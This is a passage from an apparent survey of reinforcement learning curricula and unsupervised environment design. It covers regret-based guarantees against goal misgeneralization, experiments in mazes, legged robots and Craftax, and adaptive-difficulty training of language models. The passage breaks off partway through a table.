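| | Distinguishing levels | Loss on each of them | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1% | At most 1 | At most 0.01 |
| Deployment | 90% | More than 0.8 | More than 0.72 |

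The mouse loses no return on the other levels, so its average return in training is within the tolerance of 0.02. In deployment, its average return falls short by more than 0.72.

Minimax regret rules this mouse out because its regret on a distinguishing level is more than 0.8, however rare such levels are. The theorem assumes that the agent observes the level, so one policy can be optimal on every level and the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within 0.02 of that has a regret of at most 0.02 on every level, and therefore on average under any mix of levels. Conversely, a policy within ε of the best under every level distribution must be within ε of minimax regret.

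Theorem 1 shows only that a bad policy can pass, not that training will find it. The mouse in the example would fail the tolerance if at least 2.5% of training levels were distinguishing, because it would lose more than 0.025 × 0.8 = 0.02 on average. A mouse that missed the cheese in only some of those levels could still pass. The comparison also favours minimax regret, because Theorem 2's stronger guarantee depends partly on assuming more successful training. Coming within 0.02 of the best return on every level is much harder than coming within 0.02 on average.

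### Experiments with cheese, dishes and keys

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three environments based on 13-by-13 mazes, two of which adapt mazes from Langosco and colleagues and the third their game of keys and chests:

| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Usual training level | Distinguishing level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
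| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

In Keys and Chests, opening a chest uses up one key. Collecting every key is sensible when keys are scarce, but it wastes time when there are ten keys and three chests.

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. They compared domain randomization with robust PLR and ACCEL, which replay and edit high-regret levels. Robust PLR and ACCEL each used one of two regret estimates. The practical estimate is the best return ever achieved on a level minus the student's current average return there. The exact estimate uses the level's true maximum return, which a program calculates, instead of the best return achieved. Training took 200 million steps,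 or 400 million in Keys and Chests.

They then tested the agents on 256 distinguishing levels and measured average return instead of success rates. The clearest result is how common distinguishing levels had to be before agents generalised correctly.

| Environment | Domain randomization | Regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Needed about 10% | All succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares |
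| Cheese on a Dish | Needed about 1% | Succeeded at some lower shares |
| Keys and Chests | Needed about 10% | ACCEL succeeded at much lower shares with exact regret, but did worse than domain randomization with the practical estimate |

ACCEL with exact regret was highly robust in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, even 1 in 100,000. At that rate, the random generator would supply only about 16 distinguishing levels in a run of 200 million steps, assuming each of the 256 parallel copies of the environment gets a new maze. ACCEL could multiply these levels because its edits moved walls and the mouse but not the cheese, so an edited copy of a distinguishing level was usually distinguishing too.

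Measurements of the training levels support this explanation. The regret-based teachers chose a higher proportion of distinguishing levels than the generator supplied, except in Keys and Chests with the practical estimate. The agents that failed were still competent, since they did well on ordinary levels and reached the corner or the dish on distinguishing ones.

Regret-based training took about twice as long to run because it also has to try out levels without learning from them, but the extra time alone doesn't seem to explain the results. In Cheese on a Dish, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, domain randomization gradually overcame the problem as training continued past 200 million steps. With a smaller share of distinguishing levels, it still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

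The size of the advantage depends on how strongly the environment encourages agents to follow the proxy. The researchers encoded the dish's position six times in the agent's observations and the cheese's position only once, to encourage agents to follow the dish. With a single copy of each, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares. Because the sixfold encoding was a deliberate stress test, the thresholds in the table shouldn't be read as typical of other environments.

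### Where regret-based training still failed

When the generator produced no distinguishing levels, robust PLR had none to replay, and ACCEL's standard edits couldn't create any. ACCEL generalised correctly in this case only when the researchers let its edits change the relevant feature, either by moving the cheese anywhere or by changing the numbers of keys and chests.

The problem in Keys and Chests was the practical estimate of regret, which is high for a level only if the student has done well there at least once. This rarely happens by luck when chests are scarce. ACCEL did even worse than robust PLR in this case, perhaps because its edits produced more of the levels whose regret was estimated wrongly.

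In tests with the cheese in 122 positions in one maze, an otherwise robust mouse still failed at some positions. Worst-case training failed even on ordinary levels. In most runs of Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the levels it stored were impossible to solve, compared with about 18% of random levels with the cheese in the corner.

### What the guarantee depends on

Theorem 2 covers only levels in Θ. If none of them separates the goals, an agent with the wrong goal can have zero regret. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives an example in which an agent learns to label computer code from labels that are always correct. The agent might learn to give the correct label, or the label that a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, but they differ on adversarial code.

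Other remedies need information from outside training. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent called ACE kept learning in the test levels without reward information there, and learned to pursue the coin. This method requires access to levels with the coin in new places before the agent has to perform well on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also point to methods that let an agent ask an expert when a situation is unfamiliar.

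The reward also has to be right in the rare levels, because a search that finds useful rare levels can also magnify errors in the reward. Suppose a designer rewards the mouse for reaching anything yellow, because the cheese is the only yellow object in ordinary mazes, but a few mazes contain a yellow lamp and no cheese. A mouse that ignores the lamp, as the designer would want, has high regret under this reward. A regret-based teacher would choose these mazes more often and train the mouse to seek lamps. Domain randomization would rarely choose them, so the mistake would usually have little effect on training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in such levels.

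The teacher must also find the distinguishing levels. If the regret on the levels it chooses is always within η of the highest possible regret, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η. In the example, an η of 0.1 would raise the permitted shortfall from 0.02 to 0.12. A teacher with access only to levels where the cheese is in the corner would miss the corner-seeking mouse's regret entirely, making η more than 0.8 and the guarantee almost useless.

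Several of the scores in the previous section could be too low for the levels the student most needs. Learnability and the practical regret estimate are both zero for a maze the student has never solved. If a mouse has learned to go to the corner and never reaches cheese placed elsewhere, the mazes with cheese elsewhere will score zero. PVL could also be too low, because it ignores results that are worse than predicted. The CoinRun prediction network predicted reward at the end wall with or without a coin, so moving the coin would tend to make the result worse than predicted. These scores may still work if the student sometimes finds the cheese by accident, especially early in training.

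Finally, the theorem assumes that the agent observes the level. The mice did, because they saw the whole maze. For agents with a partial view, the permitted shortfall is ε + g:

g = (lowest achievable largest regret over all levels) − (lowest achievable average regret in deployment)

In the twin T-mazes from Beukman and colleagues, the student has to guess, so its largest regret can't fall below 1. If deployment consists only of ordinary mazes that one policy can solve perfectly, the second term is 0 and g is 1. Success in those mazes earns only 0.9, so the agent could fail all of them and still satisfy the bound. If deployment consists of the two T-mazes in equal numbers, both terms are 1 and g is 0. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refinement like Beukman and colleagues', which solves the problem in rounds, could address this weakness.

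An agent that falls only slightly short of the best possible result may still not be safe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that comparisons with the best possible result can't separate suboptimal outcomes from harmful ones. They propose comparing an agent's results with what would happen if nobody deployed it. Suppose success is worth 1, deploying no agent is worth 0.99 and a disaster is worth 0. An agent within 0.02 of the best possible result could average 0.98, which is worse than deploying no agent.

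### Why training settles on a proxy

Theorem 1 leaves open why an agent would learn the proxy goal when the true goal earns slightly more. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, studied this in a version of Cheese in the Corner without inner walls. In about 60% of levels the cheese was in a random place, and in the rest it was in the corner. Training often went through three stages:

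1. The mouse moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is.
2. It heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if that is on a shortest route.
3. It heads straight for the cheese.

Stopping training in the second stage would have produced a mouse with the wrong goal, even though most levels were distinguishing. Elliott and colleagues explain the stages as a trade-off between regret and complexity. In their idealised model of learning, the simpler policy wins as long as:

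λ_complex − λ_simple > (n ÷ log n) × (G_simple − G_complex)

Here n is the number of episodes, G is a policy's average regret, and λ measures the policy's complexity by how regret changes near its network's parameters. If only 1% of levels had the cheese in a random place, instead of 60%, ignoring the cheese would add about a sixtieth as much average regret. Other things being equal, n ÷ log n would have to be 60 times larger before the mouse switched to pursuing the cheese.

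Across 25 runs, the average estimated complexity rose from 28 in the first stage to 126 in the second and 329 in the third, as the theory predicts. The researchers had chosen settings that made all three stages likely, and with some other settings the mouse skipped the second stage. They also have not proved that ordinary training follows the idealised model.

The order of training can matter too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects with a particular shape and colour, most of them on one object and then another. They then had each agent choose between the two objects in each of 276 pairs. Features of the first object often remained attractive after training on the second, and when the two objects shared a feature, agents learned less about the second object's new feature.

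Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem, so it is hard to predict which proxy an agent will learn. A curriculum that starts with the cheese in the corner might leave a lasting preference for corners, but Brown and Young did not test adaptive curricula. Neither they nor Elliott and colleagues used a regret-based teacher, so their results help explain goal misgeneralization but don't independently confirm that such teachers prevent it.

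## Do adaptive curricula beat random variety?

Adaptive curricula sometimes beat random variety, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on which random levels the comparison uses. CoinRun and the robot hand provide strong evidence that varied training helps. Testing whether it helps further to adapt the levels to the student's progress requires comparing two students that both train on varied levels, chosen in different ways.

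### What a fair comparison needs

The random baseline needs as much care as the adaptive method. A designer can randomly sample gentle terrain, harsh terrain or a mixture, and this choice can matter more than the curriculum.

The way the random baseline is coded also affects the comparison. Coward, Beukman and Foerster (2024) rewrote the main UED methods as a fast software library, *JaxUED*. Replay methods run each batch of levels for a fixed number of steps. They noticed that this suits random training badly, because switching to new levels after every batch discards unfinished episodes. Their version of domain randomization instead lets each episode finish before it draws a new level.

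Methods also need equal budgets, and the result can depend on what researchers hold equal. Suppose each update uses 8,192 environment steps, the total budget is about 246 million steps, and the replay methods choose a replay half the time:

| Method | Steps that don't train the student | Updates to the student |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | None | 30,000 |
| PLR | None | 30,000 |
| Robust PLR | Scoring new levels | 15,000 |
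| ACCEL | Scoring new and edited levels | 10,000 |
| PAIRED | The antagonist's attempts | 15,000 |

Many papers give every method 30,000 updates instead, in which case ACCEL uses three times as many steps as domain randomization. Equal updates are a reasonable standard when simulation takes little compute, and equal steps are reasonable when it takes a lot. *PACE* left PAIRED out of its comparisons because PAIRED requires extra policies and environment interactions.

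Results also vary a lot between training runs. If each method's scores have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points across runs, the mean scores of two methods with five runs each must differ by about 12 points for the difference to be statistically significant. The tests should also include levels from outside the training distribution, because the best method on familiar levels may not be the best on new kinds.

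### Fourteen curricula on five robots

*Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, October 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It compared 14 curricula for training simulated four-legged robots to walk over rough ground. The five robots were the Unitree Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour, Boston Dynamics' Spot, and W01-TEK, from Wrocław University of Science and Technology. Each curriculum was run with five seeds on each robot, for a total of 350 training runs. Every run used PPO and lasted 1 billion steps, or 300 million on W01-TEK. The policies were blind, so the robots had to feel their way over the terrain.

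Eight parameters define a level: the slope, the height and width of stairs, the width of gaps, the height and size of blocks, and the height and spacing of bumps. A difficulty setting d shrinks all the terrain features towards flat ground:

θ_d = θ_flat + d × (θ − θ_flat)

For example, a 4 cm stair becomes 1 cm high when d is 0.25. An attempt succeeds if the robot travels a set distance without falling.

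Three of the curricula are random. Uniform randomization draws levels at full difficulty, a second version uses only easy levels (d = 0.1), and a third gives each level a random difficulty between 0 and 1. The terrain curriculum adapts a standard robotics method. It keeps 256 random terrains, raising a terrain's difficulty when at least half of the robots on it succeed and lowering it when the robots travel less than half as far as commanded. The other ten curricula are versions of robust PLR, ACCEL and PAIRED.

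The table shows average success rates in per cent, first on random levels with d = 0.25 and then on held-out terrain that no method trained on, such as plain staircases and trenches. The last column shows how many "top groups" each method is in. A top group contains the best method on one robot and one set of test levels, and every method that wasn't significantly worse. There are 20 groups because each robot was also tested on random levels with d = 0.5 and at full difficulty.

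| Curriculum | W01-TEK | Go1 | Go2 | Barkour | Spot | Top groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform randomization | 85 / 53 | 35 / 30 | 20 / 20 | 21 / 22 | 15 / 10 | 0 |
| Random easy levels | 90 / 55 | 62 / 39 | 33 / 24 | 60 / 28 | 14 / 8 | 4 |
| Random mixed difficulty | 90 / 59 | 61 / 43 | 26 / 27 | 36 / 34 | 16 / 12 | 7 |
| Terrain curriculum | 88 / 59 | 62 / 46 | 34 / 28 | 60 / 43 | 17 / 12 | 13 |
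| Robust PLR | 87 / 55 | 46 / 38 | 24 / 24 | 34 / 37 | 14 / 10 | 0 |
| Robust PLR with learnability | 86 / 56 | 45 / 41 | 22 / 25 | 31 / 45 | 17 / 15 | 5 |
| ACCEL | 91 / 58 | 54 / 45 | 28 / 33 | 55 / 38 | 17 / 17 | 11 |
| ACCEL with larger edits | 91 / 59 | 49 / 42 | 25 / 26 | 51 / 42 | 17 / 14 | 5 |
| ACCEL with larger edits and learnability | 84 / 55 | 57 / 41 | 19 / 23 | 60 / 37 | 17 / 15 | 4 |
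| ACCEL with learning progress | 90 / 55 | 64 / 40 | 28 / 23 | 59 / 30 | 15 / 9 | 7 |
| PAIRED | 82 / 50 | 29 / 37 | 11 / 10 | 23 / 27 | 18 / 15 | 1 |
| PAIRED with one-way imitation | 81 / 50 | 30 / 37 | 10 / 8 | 24 / 27 | 17 / 15 | 0 |
| PAIRED with two-way imitation | 70 / 40 | 25 / 21 | 0 / 0 | 27 / 35 | 18 / 23 | 7 |
| PAIRED's regret with ACCEL's edits | 89 / 58 | 33 / 41 | 26 / 30 | 25 / 32 | 17 / 21 | 5 |

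No curriculum was in all 20 top groups. The terrain curriculum was in the most, with 13, followed by ACCEL with 11. Uniform randomization was in none.

### How much of the gain comes from easy levels?

Uniform randomization solved 34.9% of Go1's random levels, and the terrain curriculum solved 62.3%, a gain of 27.4 points. Training on random easy levels, which doesn't adapt to the student, reached 61.6%, so an easier level distribution was enough to produce nearly all of that gain. Someone comparing only the first two methods would credit the curriculum with the whole gain.

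This test probably understates the terrain curriculum's advantage. Some commands required turning, so even if Go1 had walked perfectly, it would have covered the required distance in only about 70% of its episodes. Methods that scored between 61% and 64% were therefore fairly close to the maximum.

Scores differed more on held-out terrain. On Go1, they were 30.2% for uniform randomization, 38.6% for easy levels, 42.5% for a random mixture of difficulties and 45.8% for the terrain curriculum. The mixture therefore achieved 12.3 of the 15.6 points that the curriculum gained over uniform randomization. On Barkour, it achieved 11.9 of 20.5 points, so the curriculum had a larger advantage there. On the other three robots, the mixture and the curriculum scored within half a point of each other.

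Training on easy levels even improved performance on hard ones. Students trained only on easy levels solved 13.2% of Go1's full-difficulty levels, while uniform randomization solved 3.9%, even though it trains on the distribution those levels come from. This is probably because a beginner on harsh terrain falls whatever it does, so it learns little about which actions work. The gap may also partly reflect how fast the students learn. Scores on Go1 and Barkour were still rising when training ended, so uniform randomization might catch up with more training.

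Comparing robust PLR with uniform randomization is the cleanest test of adaptive choice, because both draw from the same full-difficulty levels. On random levels, robust PLR beat uniform randomization by 11 points on Go1 and almost 13 on Barkour, although it used about a fifth of its steps to score levels. It did not significantly improve results on the other three robots. Selecting levels can therefore help, but on Go1 and Barkour it helped much less than switching to easy levels.

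ACCEL starts from the same easy levels as the easy random baseline and edits them to make them harder. It did worse than that baseline on Go1's random levels but better on held-out terrain for all five robots. It also beat the random mixture on held-out terrain for four of them, so easy levels alone don't explain its advantage there.

None of the 14 curricula moves from easy to hard on a fixed schedule. Without such a control, the benchmark can't separate the benefit of adapting to the student from the benefit of a sensible order.

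### Why the rankings changed on held-out terrain

On Go1, Go2 and Barkour, the method with the best score on random levels was not the best on held-out terrain. The sizes of the obstacles suggest why:

| Feature | Full range | Easy training levels (d = 0.1) | Random test levels (d = 0.25) | Held-out terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward stairs | Up to 5 cm | Up to 0.5 cm | Up to 1.25 cm | 2 to 8 cm |
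| Upward slope | Up to 18° | Up to 1.8° | Up to 4.5° | 5° to 20° |
| Gap width | Up to 6 cm | Up to 0.6 cm | Up to 1.5 cm | 5 to 20 cm |

Lengths are for a standard-size robot, and the benchmark scales them for other robots. Students trained only on easy levels had never encountered a stair even a third as high as the lowest held-out stair. On Go1, they could climb stairs of up to 3.5 cm in at least half of their attempts, compared with 4.1 cm for students trained with the terrain curriculum.

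Gaps seem to explain much of the rest. Nearly every random level has them, and lowering the difficulty makes them narrower but not shallower. On Barkour, the six methods whose students could cross 1 cm gaps in at least some runs all scored above 50% on random levels, while the other eight scored below 37%. Held-out trenches are at least 5 cm wide, wider than any method's students could cross on Barkour, so skill at crossing narrow gaps helped little with those trenches.

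This would explain the results of robust PLR with learnability. The Barkour students it trained could not cross even the narrowest gaps, but they were the best at climbing stairs and crossing blocks. They scored only 31% on random levels but had the highest score on held-out terrain, 45%.

### Limits of the quadruped benchmark

All the results come from simulation, with one learning algorithm (PPO) and one training budget per robot. Some of the methods are also adapted from their original versions. For example, the version with learnability uses PLR's buffer, whereas the original SFL regularly rebuilds its set of levels from a large random pool.

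Gilewicz and colleagues did not correct their significance tests for the number of comparisons. The 20 top groups involve 260 comparisons with the best method. At the usual 5% threshold, about 13 would look significant by chance even if the curricula were equally good. The number of false positives would probably be higher, because each comparison is with whichever method happened to score best.

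Counting how often a method is in the top group also favours erratic methods. On W01-TEK's random levels, PAIRED with two-way imitation averaged 70.3% with a standard deviation of 26.4 points. It was in the top group because its results varied too much to rule out that it was as good as the best method. Training on random easy levels averaged 90.2%, but its results varied so little that it fell outside the group.

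The budget counted only the protagonist's steps, so all four PAIRED methods simulated twice as many steps as the others and took almost twice as long. Despite the extra simulation, standard PAIRED did worse than robust PLR on every robot except Spot. The extra simulation is more of a concern for PAIRED with two-way imitation, which led all four tests on Spot, because the protagonist is the agent being tested and it gains some of the extra experience by learning from the antagonist.

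### Conflicting results in mazes

Two software libraries reimplement the standard maze experiments, but their results differ. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2023) found a large advantage for replay methods with *minimax*, while Coward and colleagues found almost none with the other library. The table shows success rates on held-out mazes, averaged over 10 runs.

| Code | Domain randomization | Robust PLR | ACCEL | PAIRED |
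|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older reference code | 62% | 71% | 75% | 52% |
| minimax | 55% | 82% | 83% | 63% |
| JaxUED, up to 60 walls | 69% | 66% | 72% | 61% |
| JaxUED, up to 25 walls | 54% | 46% | Not reported | 17% |

Differences in training budget explain some of the disagreement. In minimax, every method had 30,000 updates, so robust PLR needed extra simulation to score levels. In JaxUED, robust PLR had as many steps as domain randomization, and therefore fewer updates. Original PLR, which also learns from the new levels it scores, reached 72% in JaxUED with up to 60 walls, only 3 percentage points above domain randomization. The JaxUED figures gave ACCEL and PAIRED extra steps to match earlier work.

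Differences in training budget can't explain why domain randomization scored 14 points higher in JaxUED than in minimax. The libraries treat unfinished episodes differently, which may be part of the reason, but they also differ in other ways. The minimax result doesn't depend entirely on longer training either. A parallel version of robust PLR solved 80% of the mazes and took about 3 hours, the same as domain randomization, although it ran more simulations in that time.

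Coward and colleagues describe domain randomization as significantly better than every other method on levels with at most 25 walls. Their table supports this less clearly, because scores for domain randomization and robust PLR varied by 9 to 12 points between runs. Still, robust PLR had clearly won in this setting in its original 2021 experiments, so the result at least fails to replicate that advantage. Rutherford and colleagues also found random levels hard to beat on average, although their worst-case test did show differences between the methods.

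### A mostly null result in Craftax

Mazes are simple, so Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tried the same methods in *Craftax*, their survival game. They trained students for 1 billion steps, with 10 runs per method, and tested them on 20 ordinary worlds. Only original PLR did significantly better than domain randomization. Robust PLR and two versions of ACCEL did about as well, and a third version of ACCEL did worse.

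Matthews and colleagues suggest this is partly because the test worlds came from the training generator, whereas UED methods tend to do better on kinds of level held out from training. Craftax's generator also reliably produces worlds worth playing, unlike a maze generator that often makes the goal unreachable. Robust PLR therefore gains little by not training on new random levels, and it makes fewer updates.

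The worst version of ACCEL, which swapped any two tiles in the world, shows how editing can go wrong. Its students collected diamonds in more than 30% of episodes on replayed levels during training, compared with 7% in ordinary worlds. The edits may have made the game easier, for instance by moving resources close to the start, so the students practised in conditions they would rarely meet in the test.

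The later DiCode experiments in Craftax, which trained for twice as long, found no benefit even from original PLR.

### Curricula in robotics practice

Robotics researchers adopted adaptive curricula without waiting for these comparisons. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues introduced the terrain curriculum in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained thousands of simulated copies of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, on a single GPU and produced a policy for rough terrain in under 20 minutes.

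Each copy of the robot starts on an easy version of one type of terrain, such as stairs 5 cm high, and moves to a harder version when it walks off the edge of its 8-metre square. If it covers less than half the distance its target speed requires, it moves back to an easier one. A robot that completes the hardest version, with stairs 20 cm high, goes to a random difficulty so that the policy doesn't forget how to handle easier ground. Rudin and colleagues found that starting on easier terrain was essential, which fits the later results with easy levels.

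The method needs a designer who can rank terrain by difficulty, though it needs no estimate of regret and no second student. Ranking is hard when tasks vary in several ways at once. For example, it isn't obvious whether walking slowly up stairs is harder than running on gravel. The learning-progress curriculum of Li and colleagues doesn't need a ranking because it measures which tasks the robot is improving on. In their largest experiment, they combined five ranges of forward speed, six of turning speed, five terrain types and four difficulty levels into 600 tasks. With their method, the robot mastered about 80% of the tasks within 1,500 training iterations, a level that most of the alternatives hadn't reached after 3,000.

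Uniform sampling did badly in their experiments because it spent many attempts on tasks the robot always failed. They had no baseline of random easy tasks, so some of the adaptive curriculum's advantage may again come from avoiding hard tasks early on. In a simpler experiment on flat ground, they did test a fixed timetable, which raised the top speed from about 1.4 metres per second at the start to 2.5 after 1,000 iterations and 3.6 after 2,000. The robot quickly learned to walk slowly, but got much worse at it once the timetable added faster speeds. Ordering the tasks from slow to fast was therefore not enough here, although a slower timetable might have worked better.

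The reported gains tend to be smaller when the baseline is already a curriculum. *Trajectory-Level Automatic Curriculum Learning for Legged Locomotion on Unstructured Terrain* (2026) describes a method that learns to predict how difficult each route across a terrain map is for the current policy. It improved the success rate by 56.3% over training without a curriculum, but by only 18.5% over a hand-made curriculum on the hardest terrain.

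Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, tested what further adaptation adds to the standard terrain curriculum. Their method predicts where the robot is likely to tip over or knock its legs against something, and trains it there more often. All the methods had the same number of steps and six runs each, and the adaptive ones took effect only after the terrain curriculum had reached its highest level. On a test weighted towards difficult terrain, the success rates were:

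| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Terrain curriculum alone | 91.2% |
| With PLR | 92.3% |
| With learning progress | 93.8% |
| With predicted safety risk | 95.2% |

The gap between the last two is small compared with the variation between runs. The difference was clearer in tests on real robots, where policies trained with predicted risk had 63% fewer lower-leg collisions than those trained with learning progress, and fewer in each of three matched pairs of training runs. Ovinnikov and colleagues work for ANYbotics, which makes the robot. For a robot maker, a rare collision that damages hardware can matter more than a point or two of average success.

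## How are language models trained on underspecified environments?

A language model can train on an underspecified environment if a program generates the problems and checks the model's answers. The program's open settings are the free parameters Θ, and each generated problem is a level. The language model is the student, and its policy assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) based on the text so far. When a problem has a single answer, the model usually receives its reward at the end, after the program checks the answer.

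Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, define such an environment by three parts. Their sorting environment shows how they fit together:

- The input template asks the model to sort N numbers in ascending order.
- The problem generator chooses N and the numbers themselves, which together make up θ.
- The verifier compares the model's answer with the output of a sorting program and returns a reward.

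A program can sometimes set and check problems that would be hard for it to solve. To make a Sudoku, the generator fills in a valid grid and hides some of the cells, and the verifier only checks that an answer obeys the rules. To make a calculus problem, the generator picks a function and differentiates it, and the model has to recover the original function from the derivative.

Tool-use tasks are more like the maze, because the model acts many times and observes only part of the state. A level might consist of a company's database and an employee's request. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) models these environments as POMDPs, the formalism that the UPOMDP extends.

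### Why fixed problem sets run dry

Reinforcement learning for language models typically uses a fixed set of problems with known answers. Such a set becomes less useful as the model improves. The reason is easiest to see in GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used training algorithm in which the model attempts each problem several times and the algorithm compares every attempt with the group's average. Fatemi (2026), in *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training*, uses a simple version of the comparison:

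A_i = r_i − p

Here r_i is 1 if attempt i is correct and 0 if it isn't, and p is the solve rate within the group. A_i is the attempt's advantage, which determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely. If six of eight attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 0.25 and each wrong one has −0.75. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

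The average squared advantage is p(1−p), which is the learnability score from the maze and robot experiments. In the example it is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19.

The chance that all eight attempts get the same reward is p⁸ + (1−p)⁸, where p is now the model's true solve rate on the problem:

| True solve rate | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of learning nothing | 0.8% | 10% | 43% | 66% | 92% |

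The figures are the same for hard problems, so a solve rate of 0.1 also gives 43%. Over a long run, many problems in a fixed set move towards the right of this table, while those the model never solves stay useless.

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) points out that this removes the link between learnability and the expected size of an update. A group with seven correct answers out of eight then contributes about as much to the update as a group with four, although a group with all eight correct still contributes nothing. The paper adds that several attempts to reproduce R1-Zero, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, worked much better without the division.

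DAPO, a variant of GRPO, offers a partial remedy. It samples extra problems and drops the uninformative ones, on which every attempt got the same reward, until it has a full batch. Each update then contains a useful signal, but generating the dropped attempts still takes compute, and generation usually accounts for most of the compute in this kind of training.

### How RLVE adjusts the difficulty

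Zeng and colleagues' method, first released in November 2025, generates new problems that become harder as the model improves. Every environment has a difficulty setting d, a whole number from 0 upwards. In the sorting environment, a higher d means a longer list. Training in each environment works as follows:

1. The range of difficulty settings starts with only 0 in it.
2. For each new problem, the algorithm picks a setting at random from the range, and the generator produces a problem of that difficulty.
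3. The algorithm keeps count of the model's results at the top setting. After enough attempts, it checks them. If at least 90% were correct, it adds the next setting to the range. It then restarts the count.
4. If the range has grown beyond a fixed width, the algorithm drops the easiest setting.

With a width of four, for example, a range of 3 to 6 would become 4 to 7. This sliding window stops easy problems from taking up a growing share of training. Dropping them should do little harm, because a model that can sort eleven numbers can also sort ten, and Zeng and colleagues designed the environments so that harder problems include the skills needed for easier ones.

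The rule resembles the automatic domain randomization that OpenAI used for its robot hand, except that RLVE never lowers the top setting. Its 90% threshold is also stricter than one based on learnability would be. When the model reaches it, learnability at that setting has fallen to 0.09, and with eight attempts per problem, about 43% of groups would provide no training signal. A lower threshold might use compute better, but training might move on before the model has mastered the skill.

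### Adaptive and static difficulty

Zeng and colleagues compared this rule with fixed difficulty ranges of 0 to 1, 0 to 20 and 0 to 100. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a model with 7 billion parameters, separately on sorting and on multiplication.

When the difficulty range was too easy, the share of problems with mixed results eventually fell to zero and learning stopped. When the range was too wide for the model to master, some problems stayed useful, but far fewer than with adaptive difficulty, and the model did worse on new problems of the same kind and in other environments. The range of 0 to 20 had an unfair advantage because the test problems came from the same range, but adaptive difficulty still did as well or better.

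A designer could in principle find a good fixed range for sorting by trial and error. Doing so for hundreds of environments is much harder, because a setting of 5 can be trivial in one and impossible in another. When Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 256 environments at once, the top settings after 400 steps ranged from 0 to 12. Training with a fixed range of 0 to 20 in every environment gave consistently worse results.

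That baseline was weak, however. If the settings from 0 to 20 were equally likely, 38% of its problems were harder than anything the adaptive runs reached. The experiments on walking robots showed that random easy levels can achieve much of what an adaptive curriculum does, so a fixed range of 0 to 5 would have been a useful control. It would probably have become too easy in some environments, as the range of 0 to 1 did for sorting, but it might have closed part of the gap.

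### More problems or more environments?

A single sorting environment can produce unlimited problems, but they all require sorting. To test whether a wider range of tasks helps, Zeng and colleagues wrote 400 environments by hand, based on sources such as programming competitions, logic puzzles and calculus. Although a program could sort a list faster, the model has to work out every answer without running code, because the aim is to teach reasoning.

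They set aside 50 of these environments for testing and trained the same four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. Each larger collection included the smaller ones, and the training setup was otherwise identical. For all four models, accuracy on 2,500 problems from the 50 test environments rose consistently with the number of training environments.

This is some of the most direct evidence that adding kinds of task helps in a way that adding levels does not. Mandi and colleagues had found that earlier research blurred this distinction. The evidence has two weaknesses. There was only one collection of each size, so the results for 1 and 4 environments depend heavily on which environments were included. The test environments also came from the same team and the same kinds of source as the training environments.

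Tests on six outside benchmarks of mathematics, coding and logic partly address the second weakness. Zeng and colleagues started with ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its developers had already trained it for more than 20,000 GPU hours on about 136,000 problems, until it stopped improving.

| Further training | GPU hours | Average gain on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| RLVE with 400 environments | About 1,100 | 3.37 points |
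| More training on the original problems | 3,600 | 0.49 points |

The comparison shows that new environments can help when training on a fixed set no longer improves the model. But the two runs also used entirely different problems, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from adaptive difficulty. Any fresh set of good problems might have produced some of it.

A second comparison used fresh problems for both training runs. Starting from a model with no earlier reinforcement learning for reasoning, training with RLVE led to scores about 2 points higher than training for the same number of steps on DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 difficult mathematics problems. Building DeepMath-103K took about $138,000 and 127,000 GPU hours. RLVE's environments needed no such computation, but they took a lot of expert labour. Both benchmark comparisons used models with 1.5 billion parameters, so they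 don't show how large the gains would be for much bigger models.

### Choosing problems from a fixed set

A teacher can still choose which problems to use next when it has a fixed set and no generator. Foster and colleagues treat each question as a level and select questions by learnability, much as SFL selects mazes. Learnability suits this setting because the training algorithm, GRPO, already collects several attempts per question. The regret estimates PVL and MaxMC would need a network that predicts future reward, and GRPO doesn't use one.

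LILO usually draws four times as many questions as it needs for each training step. The model attempts each question eight times, and LILO trains on the quarter of the questions with the highest learnability. The experiments used small models and three algorithms: PPO, GRPO and VinePPO, a variant of PPO that estimates future reward from extra attempts.

| Algorithm | Training questions | Test accuracy without LILO | Test accuracy with LILO | Reduction in steps to match the baseline's best |
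|---|---|---|---|---|
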